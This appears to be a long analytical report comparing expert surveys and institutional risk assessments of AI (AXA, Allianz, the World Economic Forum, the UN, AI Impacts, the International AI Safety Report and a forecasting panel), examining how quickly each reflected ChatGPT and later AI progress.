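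Assuming that governments and companies took no additional measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The average was 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6 per cent for careless competition between developers or states. Experts also placed weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information among the five most severe risks. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including environmental harm and inequality, and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

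These numbers are high, and the combined risk is higher still. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. The risks overlap a good deal (for example, an AI-designed weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons), so the experts' figures don't imply a chance anywhere near 85 per cent. But they do imply at least 21.5 per cent, the figure for the highest single risk.

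The definition of catastrophe explains some of this, because it puts a loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, in the same category as a million deaths. An expert who gave inequality and unemployment a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of financial losses rather than deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could push a risk above or below 10 per cent. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

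The experts had also agreed to spend three rounds thinking about the dangers of AI, and many of them are among the paper's authors. That gives them a reason to take the work seriously but makes them a poor sample of AI researchers in general.

In February 2026 the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and their mean was 34 per cent. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033. Most of these people have chosen to work on preventing such a catastrophe, so it would be surprising if they thought it very unlikely. Their answers show what the most worried specialists believe, but are little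 evidence of whether AI researchers as a whole have become more worried.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, only 35 per cent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent chose faster progress and 27 per cent the current speed.

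Opinion appears to have shifted towards caution by at least 15 points in three years, although the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked about progress over the next five years and offered "much slower" as an option, but not a stop. It also told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that a country or company that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. This should have made slowing down more attractive in 2023, yet fewer people chose it. A real shift among researchers is therefore the most likely explanation, provided that the two groups surveyed were broadly alike.

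### Why these figures don't make a trend

Together, the surveys above and one from 2019 provide enough published numbers to chart expert alarm about AI. In the 2019 survey, run by a different team, 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors answered a question much like AI Impacts' long-run one.

| Fieldwork | Panel | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts' researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence | 5% (median) |
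| 2019 | Researchers from the same two conferences | The same | 2% (median) |
| Summer 2022 | AI Impacts' researchers | The same | 5% (median) |
| June to October 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| June to October 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts' researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% (median) |
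| Late 2025 | Delphi experts | Catastrophe within five years from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (mean) |
| February 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) |

Differences between panels and questions could produce the chart's fivefold increase in alarm between 2023 and 2026 without anyone becoming more worried. In the second half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, answers already ranged from 0.38 per cent among superforecasters to 10 per cent among researchers who received the loss-of-control wording. That 26-fold difference arose over too short a period for events to explain much of it.

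The surveys differ most in the outcomes they asked about. A million deaths would be an immense disaster, but it would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive, so it does not belong on the same axis as extinction. The periods also differ, since five years is far shorter than the long run. The AI safety leaders came closest to answering AI Impacts' question, but the AI safety community probably accounts for only a small fraction of AI Impacts' respondents. Grace thinks members of that community were more likely than others to take part, but even so, only about one respondent in ten reported a particular interest in the subject.

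Even similar surveys can be hard to compare. Respondents to the 2019 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2 per cent, while AI Impacts found 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022 among researchers from the same two conferences. Researchers may have been less worried in 2019, but small changes in wording or in who chose to respond could also explain a difference of this size.

Only AI Impacts' own surveys can reasonably be used to track a trend. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Just one of the three surveys took place after late 2022.

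Grace's team ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024. In July 2025 she replied to a forum question, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results should be out soon, and she said the same in an October post on the AI Impacts blog. That post was still the blog's newest in May 2026, and the results don't seem to have appeared since. The latest published answers in the longest-running survey of AI researchers therefore date from October 2023, eleven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Allianz has surveyed its brokers and underwriters and published the results twice since October 2023.

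## Assessments updated more often than once a year

The *International AI Safety Report* and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel both began after ChatGPT's release and follow AI more closely than a yearly survey can. The report's five publications appeared between May 2024 and February 2026. In that time, its assessment of biological weapons changed from no clear threat to a danger that AI companies could not rule out. The panel's organisers question the same experts every few weeks but seldom repeat a question, and many of the panel's forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

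### Five publications in 21 months

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start, with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British government agreed that the scientists writing the report would control its content. They review the evidence on general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, and don't recommend policies.

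The report's senior advisers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions favoured that view. The report's advisory panel also comments on drafts. Wording that satisfies all these people is likely to be cautious, so a more alarming sentence in a new edition probably means more than it would in one author's essay.

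| Version | Published | Experts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | The main risks of general-purpose AI |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | The same, with more on openly released models |
| First key update | October 2025 | – | New capabilities and the risks they affect most |
| Second key update | November 2025 | – | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |

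The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was partly out of date when it appeared. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. In the eight weeks before publication, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a reasoning model that did much better than any earlier system on hard tests of programming and science. Bengio, the chair, added a note about these results. He admitted that he had until recently thought one of the breakthroughs was out of reach, and said that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks.

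The key updates of autumn 2025 served the same purpose at greater length. In his foreword to the October update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio wrote that significant changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks. That update came almost nine months after the full report, so in summer 2025 the team's latest assessment was still a text from December 2024. The second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November, and a new full report in early February 2026.

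The 2026 edition leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and his colleagues wanted to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems and to complement a new United Nations scientific panel that considers broader concerns. They state the change in a note, so readers are less likely to mistake a missing chapter for a lower estimate of the risk. The Global Challenges Foundation also narrowed its treatment of AI, but did not explain why.

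### How the judgement on biological weapons changed

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) concluded that general-purpose AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". Few studies had tested whether AI helps people obtain a dangerous pathogen more than an internet search would, and the results were mixed. Nobody had tested whether it helps attackers with practical laboratory work, which has historically required specialist skill. There was also too little research to judge whether the next systems would help, for instance by troubleshooting experiments.

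By October 2025 the team thought that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", although it still called the evidence limited and contested. One new study had found that language models could troubleshoot virology procedures better than 94 per cent of the experts tested. Other studies showed that AI could design proteins that bind to human targets far more effectively than natural ones. Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus with stricter protections because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, and OpenAI had taken similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

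In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed heightened concern about biological weapons among the main developments of the past year. They wrote that several companies had added safeguards to their AI models because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

Some of this shift comes from a change in the standard of proof. In 2024 the team looked for clear evidence that AI helped attackers and didn't find it. In 2026 it reported that companies could not rule out such help, which can be true of a system even when there is no clear evidence that it helps attackers.

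The virology study is the best evidence that the systems themselves had changed, because it tested troubleshooting, which the team had named as a gap. But it measured the quality of the advice, and a beginner with excellent advice might still fail in the laboratory. The companies' precautions are weaker evidence, because a careful company would take the same precautions with a harmless model if its tests were inconclusive.

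The evidence on cyberattacks became much more direct. In May 2024 the team found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks. Systems could break into a very insecure website but could not carry out a longer plan. By October 2025 one AI system had found 77 per cent of the flaws organisers planted in 54 million lines of code for a US defence agency's competition. AI companies were also reporting that criminal and state-linked groups used their models. The team still said that AI struggled to complete a whole attack without human guidance, and it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

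Frequent versions can be confusing to compare. In October 2025 the team wrote that leading systems could complete software tasks that take a person over two hours, and in February 2026 it gave a figure of about half an hour. The lower figure did not mean that AI had got worse, because the October figure referred to tasks that systems complete half the time and the February figure to tasks they complete "reliably", presumably at a stricter threshold.

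### The same people, asked again

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Participants give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing. The organisers call the surveys monthly, but the eighth wave closed on 11 May 2026, so the actual interval has been closer to six weeks.

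Each wave has its own subject, such as robotics or security. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question from the opening wave. The question asks how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10.

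| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The organisers compared only people who had answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters, so the rise can't be due to new recruits, as it might be in the Allianz or United Nations surveys. The superforecasters' views changed most. In 2025 the largest group of them thought a "technology of the decade" most likely, but by spring 2026 the largest group chose a "technology of the century".

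Some individual forecasts changed much more than the average. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11 per cent lowered it by as much. Some of them had presumably learned something, while others may have given a different answer on a different day. The scale measures the size of AI's effect, whether good or bad, so the rise in the average doesn't mean that anyone had become more worried.

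In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the organisers asked directly about danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts saw a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 4.2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. For 2100 the figures were 5 per cent for AI and 10 per cent for any cause. These experts therefore attribute about half of the total risk to AI, although most of them have no special knowledge of war or disease. One wave can't show a trend, and the next may take a while, since the organisers repeated their impact question only after nine months, hardly sooner than a yearly survey would have.

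Even a three-week survey can become outdated. In the eighth wave, participants forecast a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.

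On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and came within 20 minutes of the experts' forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. The median therefore combines answers given in April, before the result was published, with answers from people who could have seen it.

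### Vote shares reported as probabilities

In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of "slow" progress. Critics soon pointed out that the experts had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid), at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

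A predicted vote share can differ greatly from a probability. One forecaster might be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate". Another might see a 23 per cent chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer 23 per cent, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote.

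The organisers had a good reason for the format, since no measurement can settle whether progress was "rapid" and a later vote gives them something to score the forecasts against. However, they accepted the criticism of how they had reported the answers and had corrected the paper by early December. It now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

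Critics also objected that the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the organisers replied that respondents only had to choose the nearest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That answers the charge that the question excluded sceptics, but it makes the 28 per cent harder to interpret, because "slow" could have been the nearest match both for people who expected no progress and for people who expected a fair amount.

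### Whether the forecasts came true

The clearest check on recent AI forecasts comes from a different group, the 421 people who at the start of 2025 answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They predicted what would happen by the end of the year, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, later compared their answers with the results. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

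| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
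| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological and similar risks to "high" | Medium | 30% chance | It did |

The respondents forecast the benchmarks well, apart from Cybench. They did worse on money and public opinion, which had no equally clear trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI also counts the biological rating as an underestimate, because many respondents had doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help. That seems a little harsh, since an event with a 30 per cent chance should happen fairly often. The question also depended on a company's rating of its own models, and OpenAI had applied its "high" safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model was dangerous.

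The expert panel started later and asked more eminent people, but its forecasts look worse. Todd (2026) scored several of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, whereas the panel's median expert had expected 75 per cent in 2030. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

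The panel had given AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By contrast, the median researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a problem of that kind. That survey appears to be the fourth from AI Impacts, whose release seems to have been delayed until September 2026.

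Todd's scorecard exaggerates the pattern somewhat. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of 2026 or for 2030 could already have been proved too slow, but not yet too fast. The questions that came due at the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and they show a milder pattern. Most panellists had expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

Frequent surveys don't seem to have made the panel accurate. Its members answered months after AI Digest's respondents and had more recent results, but most of them expected progress to slow. Many of the AI Digest respondents already expected very fast progress, so their starting beliefs probably mattered more than when they answered. Updating did help Todd. He had assumed that the acceleration of 2024 might fade, dropped that assumption by the end of 2025, and found his later forecasts more accurate.

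### What speed costs

The panel requires a lot of work from its members. The median time for each of the first three surveys was 44 minutes, so a single wave would take about 250 hours if all 339 experts spent that long. The experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation across those three waves. Todd, who cares enough about the subject to publish a review of his own forecasts, calls them "rushed".

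Some panel members may be tiring of the surveys. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves are about two thirds of the roughly 400 that the institute counted in November 2025. The organisers don't say how many of the others left and how many joined late or missed one survey. If the people most excited by AI are more likely to stay, the panel could become more optimistic about progress without anybody changing their mind. Comparing only the people who answered both times removes this effect from the measured change, but leaves a less representative group.

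The safety report's key updates put less strain on their contributors but also received less outside scrutiny. The team thanks nearly fifty companies and civil society organisations, and dozens of individuals, for reviewing the 2026 report. It thanks five people for commenting on the first update and three for commenting on the second. This lighter review seems acceptable for a short document published between full editions, and the advisory panel also gave technical feedback on the first update. But the British government checks the scores in its risk register much more thoroughly, and many of the biological studies that the team cited in October 2025 had not yet been peer reviewed or replicated.

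In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to remove the human effort altogether by launching a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes, with updates in near real time. It reports that AI matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026. The models estimate a 6 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the human experts' estimate.

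Changes in the panel can affect the dashboard's results, as they can in the yearly surveys. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on a general measure of ability, with one from each family, so a new release can replace a panel member at any time. At launch, the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. If a new model that answered 7.5 replaced the one that answered 1.5, the median would rise from 6 to at least 6.75 per cent, even if the risk itself had not changed.

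## How long each assessment took to change, and why

AXA's experts ranked AI among their top five risks 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Allianz's respondents took 37 months to do so, and the World Economic Forum's panel has never placed AI in the top five on its list of risks for the next two years. Publication schedules explain about a year of these delays. After that, respondents had at least one chance to rank AI higher, and many chose not to.

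### The delays in months

The table counts completed months from ChatGPT's release to publication. It leaves out what the Forum, Allianz and the Bulletin published in January 2023, because their respondents and board members had almost certainly made up their minds before the release.

| Series | First edition answered or written afterwards | First edition to name AI as a risk of its own | First edition with AI in the top five |
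|---|---|---|---|
| AXA, experts | 11 (October 2023) | Before the release, together with big data | 11 (4th) |
| AXA, general public | 11 (October 2023) | Before the release, together with big data | 46 (2nd) |
| World Economic Forum, ten-year list | 13 (January 2024) | 13 | 37 (5th) |
| World Economic Forum, two-year list | 13 (January 2024) | 13 | Not yet (30th in January 2026) |
| Allianz | 13 (January 2024) | 37 | 37 (2nd) |
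| United Nations | About 31 (July 2025) | About 31, together with frontier technologies | Not in the 2024 edition (17th); no rank announced for 2026 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 13 (January 2024) | Before the release; dropped in January 2024, back after 36 | Does not rank risks |
| Doomsday Clock | 13 (January 2024) | Before the release, as one of several disruptive technologies | Does not rank risks |
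| UK Government | 8 for the text (August 2023), 25 for the scores (January 2025) | 25 as a heading, 31 as a full entry | Does not score AI |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment | About 23 (October 2024) | About 23 | Does not rank risks |
| AI Impacts | 13 (January 2024) | Covers only AI | Covers only AI |
| International AI Safety Report | 17 (May 2024) | Covers only AI | Covers only AI |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 30 (launch, June 2025) | Covers only AI | Covers only AI |

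Five of these series published their first post-ChatGPT edition in January 2024. The Forum ranked AI 6th over ten years and 29th over two. Allianz included it in a category that ranked 12th. AI was prominent in the Clock's statement, but the Global Challenges Foundation didn't include it among its chapters. The AI researchers still gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance. The authors and respondents had all seen roughly the same year of news, so the time since ChatGPT's release can't explain why their assessments differed.

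### AXA's experts: 4th after 11 months, 1st after 46

AXA (2022) questioned its experts between 10 May and 9 June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT's release, and they ranked AI and big data 14th. AXA (2023) questioned them again between 10 May and 16 June 2023, five to six and a half months after the release, and AI rose to 4th. The company published the result on 30 October 2023.

The 11 months therefore consisted of about five months before the next survey opened, five weeks of collecting responses and four and a half months of processing. AXA was fairly lucky with ChatGPT's release date. If OpenAI had released it on 20 June 2022, just after that year's survey closed, the October 2023 edition would still have been the first to reflect it, and the lag would have been 16 months.

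The delay over the next 35 months was different because AI was on AXA's list throughout. The experts could have ranked it first in 2023, 2024 or 2025, but they didn't. The top six risks were in the same order in 2024 and 2025, with AI 4th both times (Atlas Magazine, 2025).

The experts then moved AI to 1st in the edition that Ipsos announced on 15 October 2026. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2024* (2024) gives 14 May to 15 June as the interview dates for the public that year, and Ipsos ran the 2025 survey from 14 May to 19 June. The survey had run on almost the same dates four years in a row, so the 2026 experts most likely answered in May and June too, about 42 months after the release. They probably changed their minds between June 2025 and June 2026, and AXA then took about four months to publish the result.

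### Allianz: 2nd after 37 months

Allianz's delay began similarly. Its panel answered in October and November 2023, at least ten months after ChatGPT's release, and Allianz published the results about three months later. In those results, AI was only the first example in the entry for new technologies, which ranked 12th. That entry rose to 10th in January 2025 and, renamed "Artificial intelligence", to 2nd in January 2026.

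The wait lasted ten months, answering and processing took three, and another 24 passed before AI appeared in the top five. The old name probably explains only part of those 24 months. The new name and the jump arrived together, but the new name probably accounts for only a minority of the extra votes, so most of the jump seems to have come from a change in respondents' views.

The British results are another reason to doubt that the old name was much of an obstacle, since they suggest that people who were worried enough about AI could find the right entry. Insurance Age's *Cyber remains top business risk but AI rising fast* (2026) reports that AI rose from 5th to 2nd among UK companies. So British respondents had apparently put it in their top five a year before the worldwide panel did, when the entry still had its old name. The British panel is small, though, with 131 people in 2026, and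 a few votes could move a risk by several places.

### Which part of the lag was longest

The three parts of institutional lag can be estimated in months for the four surveys that rank risks. The last column starts counting at the first edition that could have reflected ChatGPT and includes only the time when respondents had no separate entry for AI.

| Series | Waiting for fieldwork | From the start of fieldwork to publication | Waiting for a separate entry |
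|---|---|---|---|
| AXA | 5 | 6 | None |
| World Economic Forum | 9 | 4 | None |
| Allianz | 10 | 3 | 24 |
| United Nations | 14 | 17 | None |

At AXA, waiting for the next survey and publishing its results took about equally long. At the World Economic Forum, the wait for the next survey was the longest part of the delay, because ChatGPT came out eight weeks after the previous one had closed. The Forum revised its list in time for the next survey, which shows that a publisher can do this quickly. At Allianz, the longest part was nominally the 24 months without an AI entry on the list, although the missing entry probably held back fewer votes than that figure suggests.

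The United Nations took longest to publish. It had no earlier survey to repeat, so it spent the 14 months before fieldwork designing one. Another 17 months passed between the first answers and the report. AI does not explain that delay, since the results for floods and debt were just as late. The UN's second survey took only seven months from the first answers to publication.

The Clock's delay was almost entirely a wait for the next annual report, because its Board had just issued one. The American assessment was delayed almost entirely by the writing, since Congress ordered it three weeks after ChatGPT's release and RAND delivered it 22 months later. Governments took about a year to commission the International AI Safety Report, and the interim version then took six months to write.

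Decisions about format were the main obstacle to an earlier full entry on AI at the Global Challenges Foundation and in the UK Government. The foundation already had an AI chapter but removed it. British officials wrote about AI within eight months, but they had classed it as a chronic risk, which kept it off the grid, and their full analysis of chronic risks did not appear until July 2025.

A series that used to publish quickly can also slow down. AI Impacts released the results of its October 2023 survey within three months, but the results of a survey it seems to have run in December 2024 apparently didn't come out until September 2026, 21 months later.

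### Time horizons, lists and panels

In 2023, AI's rank was closely related to the time horizon. The expert panels of the Forum, AXA and Allianz ranked it high over five to ten years and low over one or two.

The pattern does not hold outside that group. The United Nations asks about the period up to 2050, the longest horizon of any of these surveys, yet its respondents ranked AI only 17th of 28 risks in early 2024. AXA asked the general public about the same five to ten years as its experts, and the public ranked AI 11th in 2023. Allianz's respondents later moved AI to 2nd with no change in horizon. A longer horizon can raise the rank of a risk that people already expect to grow, but it does not create that expectation.

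Fixed lists of risks only partly explain the delays. AXA had a suitable entry before ChatGPT existed, but its experts still ranked it 14th in 2022. The Forum created an entry within a year, but that entry has stayed near the bottom of the two-year list. Adding an entry doesn't create concern about AI, although the lack of one can hide it, as it still does in the British register.

The choice of respondents matters more, and AXA's survey shows this most clearly. Its experts and its sample of the public answer at about the same time of year, choose from the same list and consider the same future period. AI reached the experts' top five after 11 months and the public's after 46, so the difference must come mainly from who was answering. Most of the experts worked at AXA (87 per cent in 2023), many of them in risk management, distribution or marketing. They may well have heard colleagues discuss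 what generative AI would mean for insurance long before the subject reached most households.

A change in the panel is a much weaker explanation for the jump itself. Europeans made up about 52 per cent of AXA's experts in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2023, which could have shifted the worldwide ranking. But a change in the regional mix can't explain why AI rose within all four regions, from outside the top ten in 2022 to between 3rd and 7th in 2023.

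National panels can also lag behind the worldwide result or differ from it. Whitehead (2026), in *Moroccan Experts Rank Cyber Risk Ahead of AI*, reports that Moroccan experts ranked cyber risk first in the 2026 AXA survey, the same edition in which AI led worldwide for the first time. The two results are consistent because the worldwide ranking averages answers from places that disagree.

### Wars, prices and products

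In spring 2022, war and inflation pushed AI down AXA's list. AI had been in the experts' top ten in 2020 or 2021. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy risks rose 13 places to 4th, and three economic risks entered the top ten together for the first time. Each respondent could name only five risks, so votes for gas supplies or inflation left fewer for other risks.

How much a crisis crowds out AI depends on the voting rules. Crowding is worse in Allianz's survey, where each respondent has three votes. The Forum's respondents rate each risk separately, so a war doesn't take votes from AI, and AI's score can stay the same while its rank falls. Geoeconomic confrontation is 1st and armed conflict 5th on the Forum's two-year list in 2026, but removing both would only raise AI from 30th to 28th.

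Competing crises also fail to explain AI's rise to 1st at AXA in 2026. Energy rose from 8th in 2025 to 5th, and geopolitical instability stayed in the top three, so if crises crowd out AI, it should have fallen or stood still that year. The fading of Covid-19 may have helped AI a little in 2023, when pandemics fell from 5th to 9th among the experts, but pandemics were only one of the ten risks AI passed that year.

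AXA credited the 2023 jump to ChatGPT, and the timing fits. Risks connected with the future of work also rose, from 17th to 12th, and among those who chose them, the share who did so mainly out of fear of automation rose from 33 to 37 per cent. But the experts' most common reason for choosing AI was that an advanced system might threaten humanity's existence, and 64 per cent of experts wanted a break in research on AI and other disruptive technologies. Few of them can have come to fear an existential threat by using ChatGPT alone, but it seems to have given them a reason to think about an argument that had been around for years.

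The public used ChatGPT too, and 70 per cent wanted the same break in research, but they still ranked AI 11th. Allianz's respondents may have been influenced more by their own companies adopting AI. Allianz (2026) connects AI's rise in the ranking with accelerated adoption during 2025. That makes sense for a survey about business risk, since a company is exposed to failures of its own AI systems only after it adopts them. If this explanation is right, industries that adopted AI early should have ranked it highly a year or two before the rest. Allianz could check this because it asks each respondent to choose an industry.

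### What attention does to perceived risk

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how often people died from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. A year later, Barbara Combs and Slovic compared these errors with the contents of two newspapers, which carried far more stories about violent deaths than about diseases. The errors ran in the same direction as the coverage, although that doesn't prove that the newspapers caused them.

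The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. The economist Justin Gallagher found the same habit among buyers of flood insurance. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) shows that Americans bought more of it in the year after a flood and then gradually let it lapse, although one flood hardly changes the chance of the next.

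If concern about AI worked like this, it should have risen quickly after ChatGPT and then faded. Concern about pandemics did follow that pattern among the experts on AXA's panel, who ranked them 1st in 2020 and 9th in 2023. The panel's rankings can also change quickly. Climate change went from outside the experts' top ten in 2014 to first in 2015, shortly before the Paris climate conference, though the panel also grew from 156 to 620 people that year. But the experts already had pandemics in their top ten in 2018 and ranked them higher in 2019, before Covid-19.

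AI has not faded in the rankings. AXA's experts kept it in 4th place for three editions and then raised it. A flood ends, but AI companies kept releasing stronger models, which may have kept the subject fresh in experts' minds. The experts may also have been responding to the models themselves rather than to how fresh the subject was. The rankings fit both explanations.

Media coverage alone predicts little about how quickly an assessment reranked AI. The general public saw roughly the same headlines as the experts but was much slower to move AI up. The Forum's panel has kept AI near the bottom of its two-year list through three years of constant coverage. Coverage may be necessary for a jump in ranking, but it is not sufficient, because these surveys include many cases of heavy coverage with no jump.

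### The alarm of September 2026

In early September 2026, estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, which researchers had been quoting to one another for years, reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent.

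Most of the numbers that shocked people were old. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, that Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 per cent, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance that things would go very badly. One of the new warnings came from Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board the same week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

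In *AI Risks* (2026), published by the Clark Center Forum on 25 September, Duncan Weldon wrote that AI risk seemed to have gone mainstream over the previous couple of weeks. A day later, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reported a Public First poll for Politico in six Western countries. In France, 62.3 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and the share was clearly lower in Germany and Spain. A single poll can't show how many people already held this view in August.

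The alarm is a useful check on the surveys because it very quickly changed how much people heard about AI. Respondents to the yearly surveys published in 2026 almost certainly answered before it.

| Series | Latest answers | Published | First edition that could reflect the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | August to September 2025 | 14 January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Allianz | October to November 2025 | 14 January 2026 | January 2027 |
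| United Nations | 19 February to 24 April 2026 | 15 September 2026 | 2028 |
| AXA | Probably May to June 2026 | 15 October 2026 | October 2027 |

The last column assumes that every publisher publishes on schedule. The Doomsday Clock's latest setting, the UK register of July 2026, and the forecasts of catastrophe that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made in May and June also predate the alarm.

While the alarm was still fresh, the United Nations and AXA both announced that concern about AI had risen. The UN's respondents had finished more than four months earlier, and AXA's had almost certainly finished about three months earlier, unless the company changed a timetable it had kept for four years. Neither rise therefore depended on millions of people reading about extinction, which makes both a little more convincing as evidence of steady reassessment.

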